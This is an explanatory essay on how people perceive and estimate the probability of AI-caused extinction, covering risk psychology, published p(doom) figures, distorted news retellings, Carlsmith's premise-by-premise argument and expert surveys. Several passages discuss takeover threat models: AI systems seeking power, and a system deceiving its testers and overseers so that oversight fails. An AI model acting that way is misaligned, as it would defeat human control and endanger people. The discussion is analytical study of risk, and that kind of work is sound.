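His main evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine taking part in a study with some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. For some the bad outcome was losing $20, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

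| Bad outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance | Second payment ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

Payments in proportion to the risk would have differed by a factor of 99. People facing the loss of money varied their payments by less than that but clearly responded to the odds, while people facing a shock paid nearly as much to avoid a remote chance as a near certainty. Rottenstreich and Hsee explain that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people are very sensitive to the differences between impossible and possible and between nearly certain and certain, but much less sensitive to everything in between. If they are right, learning that a dreadful thing is possible affects people much more than learning how likely it is.

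Another experiment in the same paper did not replicate. Forty people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they had only a 1 percent chance of getting what they chose, 70 percent preferred the kiss, compared with 35 percent when they were certain to get it. Klein and colleagues (2018) put the choice to 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated 28 published findings. In their sample, 47 percent chose the kiss when it was unlikely and 51 percent when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. This replication did not test the shock experiment, but it weakens the general theory meant to explain both results.

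Sunstein asked 83 law students in Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description, and others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". When the risk rose from one in a million to one in 100,000, the average payment rose from $71 to $194 with the plain description and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. Students who read the gruesome description responded less to the tenfold increase, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

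Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report experiments in which people would pay the same amount to remove a vividly described arsenic risk even when the risk was ten times larger. People also demanded the same price to accept a shock whether its chance was 1 percent or 100 percent.

Fear is only part of the explanation, because people handle small probabilities poorly even when they are calm. Sunstein cites a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered about the same insurance premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. Few people can intuitively grasp such numbers, especially when they see only one.

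When Viscusi gave people two conflicting assessments of a danger, one from government and one from industry, they treated the more alarming one as more informative, whichever side it came from. If people respond to AI in the same way, someone who hears one expert put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and another put it at 0.1 percent will lean towards the first, even with no reason to think that expert is better informed.

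### Disasters that nobody has experienced

People also make the opposite mistake and treat a small risk as zero. In insurance experiments that Sunstein describes, people would pay little or nothing to cover a risk below some threshold, but much more than the expected loss to cover one above it. In another study, 90 percent of people said they would not wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 50,000 trips, or about two a day for 70 years, that chance adds up to roughly 1 in 80.

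Experience often encourages this kind of neglect. People who live on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. More people insure their homes after an earthquake, but the number then falls steadily as memories fade.

In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues contrasted decisions from description, where people read the odds, with decisions from experience, where they learn the odds by sampling outcomes. People who learn by sampling tend to choose as though rare events were less likely than they are, partly because small samples often contain no rare events. If an outcome has a 10 percent chance on each draw, a person who draws seven times has about a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing it.

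On Hertwig's account, people's daily experience of AI systems that have not killed them could make them too complacent. But nobody has experienced human extinction, so what people know about it comes from descriptions, often vivid ones, which could make them too afraid. Both influences may affect the same person, and the experiments described here do not show which is stronger for AI, because none of them measured beliefs about it.

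### Biased audiences and sound arguments

These findings explain how people react to a danger, but they don't measure how large it is. They therefore don't justify dismissing warnings about AI on the grounds that people only believe them because the scenarios are frightening. A nervous driver may greatly overestimate the chance of a crash on the next trip and still be right to wear a seat belt. For the same reason, the findings don't justify dismissing sceptics as people who can't imagine what they have never seen.

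To show that a warning is unsound, a critic has to find the fault in the argument itself. If the writer left out a condition, the critic can restore it and work out what the argument still supports. In the invented example above, restoring both conditions reduces the chance of extinction from 50 percent to 5 percent. That would be a serious correction, but a 5 percent chance of everyone dying would still be alarming.

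The psychology is more useful for questioning how people arrived at their estimates. A critic can fairly ask someone who has spent years working out how AI could destroy humanity whether they thought as much about how it might not. If someone puts the chance near zero, the critic can ask whether they have evidence of safety or have merely never seen this kind of catastrophe.

Someone who describes a frightening scenario may still have a probability in mind. Sunstein himself advises governments that want to raise concern about a genuine danger to draw attention to the worst case instead of emphasising statistics. A careful forecaster who followed that advice might sound much like someone who had never considered the odds.

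## Do prominent AI extinction warnings state a probability?

Many of the people best known for warning about AI have given a numerical estimate of the danger, but the joint statements they sign do not. The table below lists eighteen public warnings from March 2023 to October 2026: joint statements with prominent signatories, one official speech, one book, and individual warnings that drew wide press attention. It omits people who dismiss the danger. Journalists like to repeat warnings that include a number, so the table can't show how common numbers are among warnings in general.

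The wording of the two joint statements from 2023 comes from their publishers, in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Most of the figures for individuals come from journalists. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives those for Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports Roman Yampolskiy's, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists those for Sam Altman, Dan Hendrycks and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

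Several warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. "None" means that the warning does not include the item. A dash means that the journalist did not report the item, though the speaker may have given it.

| Warning | Number | Event | Deadline | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
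| Pause letter, March 2023 | none | "loss of control of our civilization", raised as a question | none | labs keep racing to build more powerful systems |
| Center for AI Safety sentence, May 2023 | none | extinction | none | none |
| Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, September 2023 | none | extinction | none | none |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | — | — |
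| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025 | none in the title | everyone dies | none | someone builds superintelligence |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | none | a range of harms, up to "potential human extinction" | none | companies build superintelligence |
| "Pacing the Frontier", letter by AI company staff, July 2026 | none in its appeal | none in its appeal | none | none |
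| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist and Nobel laureate, repeated August 2026 | 10–20% | extinction | — | — |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | up to 20% | extinction | — | — |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom" | — | — |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% | "doom" | — | — |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher and author | over 95% | "doom" | — | — |
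| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | over 0% | "doom" | — | — |
| Jacob Coxon, departing Anthropic researcher, September 2026 | none | AI kills everyone | end of the decade | labs build self-improving superintelligence |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | none, though his worry is superintelligence |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic researcher, September 2026 | none | "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" | next few years | none |
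| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member, September 2026 | none | permanent loss of control, after which most people could die | none | people build superintelligence without better alignment |
| Nate Soares, AI researcher and author, October 2026 | over 50% | humans are gone | ten years | none, though his worry is superintelligence |

Only the rows for Hubinger and Soares combine a number, a specific event and a deadline. When an interviewer asked Soares whether humans might not be around in ten years, he answered "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", according to Business Today. That is a forecast, whereas the title of his book is a conditional, and the two together show where his doubts lie. By this route,

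chance of extinction within ten years = chance that someone builds superintelligence in time × chance that it then kills everyone in time.

Suppose we take the title almost literally and set the last factor at 95 percent. The total then exceeds 50 percent only if the chance that someone builds superintelligence in time is above 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 53 percent. On these assumptions, Soares's uncertainty is mostly about whether anyone will build it soon, with very little about what would happen next.

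Some of the numbers are only minimums. Hubinger's "over 10 percent" is consistent with a belief of 11 percent or 60 percent. The figure for Altman, "over 0 percent", is a possibilistic claim, since it means only that doom is possible.

### The same people, alone and together

None of the four joint statements gives a probability, while nine of the twelve individuals do. Lists of p(doom) estimates inflate the proportion for individuals because they leave out people who never gave a number. It is fairer to compare what the same people have said alone and together. Hinton, Amodei and Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, and Hendrycks directs the organisation that published it. Musk, Soares and Yampolskiy signed the pause letter. So at least seven of the nine people who gave a probability have also backed a joint statement without one, although some may have settled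 on a number only later.

The pause letter, which has gathered 31,810 signatures, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It does not mention extinction. It says developers should build powerful systems only when they have good grounds for confidence that the risks are manageable, and that safety rules should ensure such systems are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". This puts the burden of proof on developers, who have to show that a disaster is unlikely, so critics need not say how likely it is. The standard is weaker than the one Schneier complained about, which demands proof that the nightmare is impossible. But the letter does not say how small a chance of disaster would be acceptable.

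The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence also states no probability. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. They asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. A government could accept that request without agreeing on how likely extinction is, because the ability to slow development is useful over a wide range of probabilities.

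The signatories of the 2023 sentence declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable concerns. The sentence compares only the priority these dangers deserve, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's press release compares the dangers themselves, putting the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who regards all such estimates as wild guesses, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Scribner reports. Someone could agree with him about the odds and still sign the sentence, reasoning that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

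### Evasion or the price of agreement

The signatories may have given no probability because they want to avoid scrutiny, as Chertoff seemed to when he defended his homeland security budget, or because they disagree too much to settle on one.

The figures that Shendruk lists support the second explanation. They give a p(doom) of "over 0 percent" for Altman, who signed the 2023 sentence, and over 80 percent for Hendrycks, who published it. People with such different views could have agreed on a minimum probability, but only one that the least worried signatory would accept. If that person will say only "more than zero", the strongest joint claim is that a risk exists, which the phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" already implies. An average would not have worked either, because someone who believes 1 percent and someone who believes 80 percent would both refuse to sign a statement that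 says 40.

The organisers also said they wanted a short text that many people could support. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help. The introduction to the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* gives its purpose as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon had all signed it. The pause letter's footnotes also reflect a coalition, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of language models. Bender and Gebru have both since published criticism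 of the attention given to extinction.

There is also some evidence of evasion. Hendrycks told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Stakes are what we could lose, and the public might reasonably also want to know the odds. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, they are hiding numbers that would sound alarmingly high. Mueller and Stewart suspected homeland security officials of leaving out likelihoods for the opposite reason, because including them would have made the threats look smaller.

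Disagreement among the signatories seems the better explanation for why the joint statements give no probability, because people who wanted to conceal their estimates would hardly have given them to reporters. That doesn't excuse von der Leyen, who, as Bareis and colleagues note, repeated the warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. She had no co-signatories to satisfy, and she could ask her own experts how likely extinction was.

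The signatures are not evidence for any particular probability of extinction. Someone could have signed the 2025 statement without fearing extinction at all, because its introduction also mentions economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and threats to national security.

### What people mean by "doom"

People who do give numbers are often describing different events. The Canadian newspaper L'Express and Shendruk both define p(doom) as the probability of human extinction, but Scribner notes that some people also count the collapse of civilisation. A programmer in Boston first used the term in 2009 and Yudkowsky later popularised it, according to L'Express, which relies on a 2023 New York Times article.

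In 2025 Amodei told Axios that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". That could include extinction, but also a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power or an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Scribner gives Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 percent for "a catastrophic outcome". Shendruk's table lists the same range under p(doom), which she defines a few lines earlier as extinction, so a reader would conclude that Amodei puts the chance of extinction as high as one in four.

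He may, but nothing in his words commits him to it. Suppose that he thinks one in five of the really bad outcomes would kill everyone. His probability of extinction would then be

0.25 × 0.2 = 5 percent,

which is below Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, although Amodei's headline number is higher.

Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, separated the events more carefully. He wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people "could die" if that happens. "Expect" implies that he thinks loss of control is more likely than not under that condition. "Could" doesn't indicate how likely the deaths are, and the death of most people would not be extinction.

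Some estimates deliberately cover existential catastrophes of every kind, not only extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), which is too early for the table, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. Hubinger's similar figure of "over 10 percent" is much more alarming because it is for a narrower event and a period only a tenth as long.

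"Catastrophe" can also mean something far milder than extinction. Scribner's article about how AI might kill everyone includes a chart from a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 percent. A hurried reader could easily mistake the chart for a forecast of extinction by 2030.

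### Numbers in academic papers

Famous warnings are a small part of the writing on the subject. For their review, Bareis and colleagues searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 for work that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". They found 233 items, including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 of the other 188 after reading the abstracts, and 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three authors read each paper and recorded, among other things, how it handled probability and timing.

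They report that calculations of probabilities, thresholds and occurrences are "very widespread" in this literature, but they don't say, in the text or the results summary table, how many of the 81 papers contain one. They have published the list of papers, so someone else could count.

A count of warnings that state a probability would need to separate forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive from estimates of the danger from AI, because a paper can give many probabilities without estimating how likely extinction is. Several papers cite a survey in which experts gave, on average, a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2061, and Turchin puts the chance of it arriving within the next few years at 5 percent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do estimate the danger, and suggest that AI agents built on language models could help to reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned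 AI to about 0.05 percent. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, but the review quotes no probability for this claim.

Even so, the finding counts against the simple charge that people who warn about AI reason only from what is possible. When Mueller and Stewart looked for likelihoods in homeland security documents, they found adjectives instead of numbers. Bareis and colleagues, by contrast, found many calculations in academic work on AI risk, and they object to them on the grounds that figures make speculation look objective.

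### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's number

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

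Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, publicly backed him within hours. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* quotes a follow-up in which he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence that emerges through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

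Hubinger wrote in his post that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, but he presented his estimate of the probability, over 10 percent, as his own view ("I personally"). His colleague Samuel Marks similarly wrote that developers believe extinction "could happen in the next few years", as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Marks gave no probability, though he added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

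Coxon never gave a number of his own in the interviews that followed, but he did add dates. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. Because he said only that this "could" happen, the date makes the warning feel more definite without making it easier to prove wrong.

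Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. In an August safety assessment, it had said there was a low risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by automating AI research, but that it was less confident of this than before. This is consistent with Hubinger's forecast, since the company was assessing its own models and he was forecasting what might happen over ten years. Anthropic didn't put a number on the risk, and the only number came from Hubinger, an employee speaking for himself.

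### How the claim changed in retelling

The two posts were easy to mix up. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which means 2030 at the latest, while Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. Some newsrooms kept them apart, including Tom's Hardware in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, but others did not. L'Express reported that Coxon was convinced of a 10 percent chance within ten years. The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, also attributes Hubinger's deadline to Coxon. Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly but a few paragraphs later described a greater than 10 percent chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

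The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and attributes the result to Coxon, though nobody quoted in the article had made that claim. The article itself credits Hubinger and gives Hubinger's deadline correctly.

Moving the deadline to 2030 makes the forecast much worse. Suppose that Hubinger's figure were exactly 10 percent and that the danger were the same every year. From September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years, so the chance of extinction by then would be

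1 − 0.9^(4.3 ÷ 10) ≈ 4.4 percent.

The retelling more than doubles the figure. The true gap is probably wider, because Hubinger considers present models fairly safe and fears later ones, so more of his 10 percent would fall after 2030.

Other retellings changed the speaker or the conditions. The summary above The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes the estimate to Anthropic, but the article itself attributes it to Hubinger. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) changes "more than 10%" to "10%", and its summary adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger's estimate did not include. If there were an even chance of proper safeguards, and they removed the danger completely, a 10 percent risk without them would be only 5 percent overall.

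Some retellings weaken a warning. Scribner wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction in the next decade, which is a far weaker claim than 10 percent. Business Today summarised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a warning that superintelligent AI "could" develop goals that threaten human survival, replacing the book's "will" with "could". These examples show several ways to distort a claim, but they are not a systematic sample, so we can't use them to judge which is the most common.

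### How the public heard "10 percent"

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's reply for either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said she was shocked, but also that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Coxon had denied in his original post that this was a marketing stunt. A commercial motive would be a good reason to ask Hubinger for his evidence, but it wouldn't show that his number was wrong. It is also not obvious that a company's share price benefits when a senior employee says the company has no plan for controlling its future products.

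Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators on the dangers of AI. Axios compared the public's reaction to that of passengers hearing from Boeing's head of safety, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. But Axios suggested that inside an AI company, a 10 percent p(doom) "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty" about a technology without precedent.

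If researchers use the number that way, it may not be a probability in the usual sense. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such estimates is "just making a wild guess". A wild guess can still express a real degree of belief if the speaker reasons and acts accordingly. One way to check is to ask for estimates by several dates. Anyone who expects the danger to continue after 2030 should give a lower probability of extinction by 2030 than by 2036. Someone who answers "10 percent" for every date is saying little more than that they can't rule extinction out.

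## How do people arrive at a probability of AI extinction?

Most of the well-known estimates were published without an explanation of how they were reached. Hubinger, for example, gave his in a social media post. Some researchers do explain their methods. Some break a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, some list the ways people might survive, and others survey thousands of AI researchers and report the median answer. Most of them estimate the probability of a broader set of outcomes than extinction, so their results are easy to misread as probabilities of extinction alone.

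### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, produced one of the best-known calculations. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the probability that, by 2070, people permanently lose control of the world to AI systems that seek power. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, using a reasonably accurate model of what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

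Each probability in his argument assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six gives the chance that they all hold.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
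| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. His note on the change gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had come to consider more likely.

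He argues for some of these figures in much more depth than others. The 65 percent for the first premise is his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report, and he says he hasn't thought much about the sixth. He finds the third especially hard to judge. He thinks it would be very difficult to build a system whose goals are right in every conceivable situation, but that a system only has to behave acceptably in the situations it actually meets, and that ordinary testing should catch many systems that wouldn't. But a system might pretend to be safer than it is, or a company might release one it had doubts about because its rivals were about to release theirs.

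Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings, which bears on both the fourth and fifth premises. He notes that people have held back from cloning humans and that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. He also notes that $1 trillion in damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of everyone losing control. But a world that had ignored the warnings and suffered that much damage would already be in serious trouble, so he puts the probability of the fifth premise not far below 50%.

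Small changes to these figures alter the answer a great deal. If we raise the third and fifth premises from 40 to 55 percent and leave the rest alone, the result is

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 9.7 percent.

Carlsmith assigns 40 percent to two of his premises. If we lower both to 25 percent, the resulting risk falls to about 2 percent, and if we raise both to 55 percent, it rises to almost 10 percent. Few people could explain why 40 percent is right for either premise and 25 or 55 is wrong. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the premises, his total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. He adds that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which considerations he has in mind.

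Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he put his own numbers into the argument before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent. The two results are close, but both used the same six steps, so their agreement can't show that the steps were well chosen.

### Does the number of steps decide the answer?

Critics of this method say that a long list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Someone unwilling to give any premise more than 90 percent will arrive at 53 percent at most for an argument with six premises (0.9⁶) and 28 percent at most for one with twelve, even if the longer version only describes the same events in more detail.

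Carlsmith accepts that this could happen and describes two related problems. First, people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. The fifth premise, for example, concerns a world in which companies have released dangerous systems and failed to stop a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world may be bad at stopping AI systems from taking over, even if it seems unlikely today that anyone would let that happen. Second, a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, for example, without a strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound on the chance of a power-seeking catastrophe.

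*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith should ask how people might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how they might avoid one. Nate Soares had raised a similar concern, that it may be more natural to think of the risk as having many alternative routes than as a single chain. Suppose lasting safety requires researchers to learn how to align AI, every leading company to use the method, and governments to stop anyone who refuses. If each has an 80 percent chance, the chance of safety is 0.8³, or about 51 percent, and the chance of failure is about 49 percent. A forecaster who is reluctant to express confidence would make catastrophe look improbable with Carlsmith's list and fairly likely with this one.

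Carlsmith replies that leaving out the steps can also mislead, because a short argument or a direct guess at the conclusion can hide how many things have to go wrong. He made the same reply to critics in the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. A story about AI taking over may read smoothly but contain a weak step that nobody notices until someone writes it down as a separate premise. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He doubts that this proves much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

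To get a probability of extinction from Carlsmith's list, we have to add the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone, because his definition of catastrophe includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), even the collapse of civilisation would not imply extinction. People live all over the world, and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure, so a process that destroyed every major institution would need some further mechanism to kill the survivors. If half of Carlsmith's catastrophes ended in extinction, his 5 percent would become about 2.5 percent. Anyone who quotes the 5 percent as the probability of extinction is assuming, probably without realising it, that every such catastrophe would kill everyone.

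Tversky and Koehler's support theory predicts the opposite error when a forecaster lists alternative routes to disaster instead of steps that must all happen. A forecaster can guard against both errors by estimating the probability each way and investigating any large difference between the results.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The two plateaus in the table below would make the first premise false, and alignment or oversight would make the second false.

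| Survival story | Why people survive | Main difficulty, according to the philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI has improved quickly, with enormous funding, and could help to improve itself |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into such systems | The whole world would have to agree, although each country or company would gain by carrying on |
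| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us | Resources are scarce and people intend to control AI, so its goals may well conflict with ours |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and there are limits to how reliable people can make them |

They compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a disaster gets through only if the holes line up. This gives them a way to estimate p(doom), by multiplying the chance that each story fails, given that the ones before it have failed:

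p(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban) × P(no alignment) × P(oversight fails).

Suppose, as an invented figure, that each of the four stories has a 50 percent chance of failing if the earlier ones fail. Then p(doom) is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. Cappelen and his co-authors argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in these stories to rule out any significant risk. The arithmetic doesn't make this obvious, because an optimist can bring p(doom) down to 1 percent by giving each story about a 68 percent chance of working if the earlier ones fail. The philosophers might reply that a 1 percent chance of doom is itself significant.

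Their warning that the holes may not be independent is a better reply. If alignment fails because a system has learned to deceive its testers, the system may also be good at deceiving its overseers. If the chance that oversight fails rises from 50 to 90 percent and the other figures stay the same, p(doom) comes to about 11 percent.

They also consider the next few thousand years, which makes doom more likely than it would be by 2070. If oversight has a 0.1 percent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance that it fails at least once is about 4 percent over 45 years and 63 percent over 1,000 years. Their "doom" includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes futures in which AI governs but allows people a good deal of freedom in their own lives, though Carlsmith would count some of these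 futures as catastrophes.

Cappelen and his co-authors acknowledge that their approach shifts the burden of proof. Sceptics can usually criticise a story of destruction as speculative, but here they have to tell a story of survival that is open to the same criticism. This is fair to sceptics who are confident that things will go well, since they must be relying on some such story, but less fair to those who simply see no good reason to believe that powerful AI would destroy humanity. The calculation counts any future outside the four stories as doom. For example, a hostile AI might blunder and lose even if nobody had built reliable safeguards. Adding that as a fifth story with a 50 percent chance would lower p(doom) from 6.25 percent to about 3 percent.

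### What AI researchers answer

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the danger from AI four times. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the main question on extinction, respondents estimate how likely progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no deadline and, like Carlsmith's argument, covers more than extinction.

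AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. Their median answer to the main question was 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

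The mean is much higher than the median because some people gave very high answers. The commentator Richard Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1 percent or less and another quarter at 25 percent or more, with answers as high as 100 percent. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a fair description of the answers, and quoting only "10 percent" hides the disagreement.

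The median for the same question was 5 percent in 2023 and doubled in a year, but the researchers' opinions may have changed much less than that. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can drop from 10 percent to 5 if slightly under half of them say 10 percent or more. DailyAI reports that in 2023 between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, depending on the question. The 51 percent in the later survey is just inside that range.

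The 2022 survey shows how unsteady these medians are. Researchers gave a median of 10 percent for extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI, but 5 percent for the same outcome caused by AI in any way. The first is one way for the second to happen, so it cannot be more likely. No respondent contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions.

The wording made an even larger difference to researchers' predictions about AI progress. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about machines taking over every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. If two similar questions produced answers 56 years apart, a differently worded question about extinction could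 well have produced a different median. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question in the 2023 survey, although respondents were free to answer zero.

Nine in ten of the people invited to the latest survey did not answer, and they may be less worried than those who did. If only 30 percent of them would have given a probability of at least 10 percent, the share among everyone invited would be about 32 percent, well below the reported 51. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reported that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That makes bias from differences between groups less of a concern, but worried people within each group could still have been more likely to reply. The researchers who ran the latest survey also suspect that it includes too few staff from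 leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

Even a perfect sample would show only what AI researchers believe. They know how to build AI systems, but a forecast of extinction also depends on how governments, companies and armies would react. Forecasting tournaments instead recruit people for their accuracy at forecasting.

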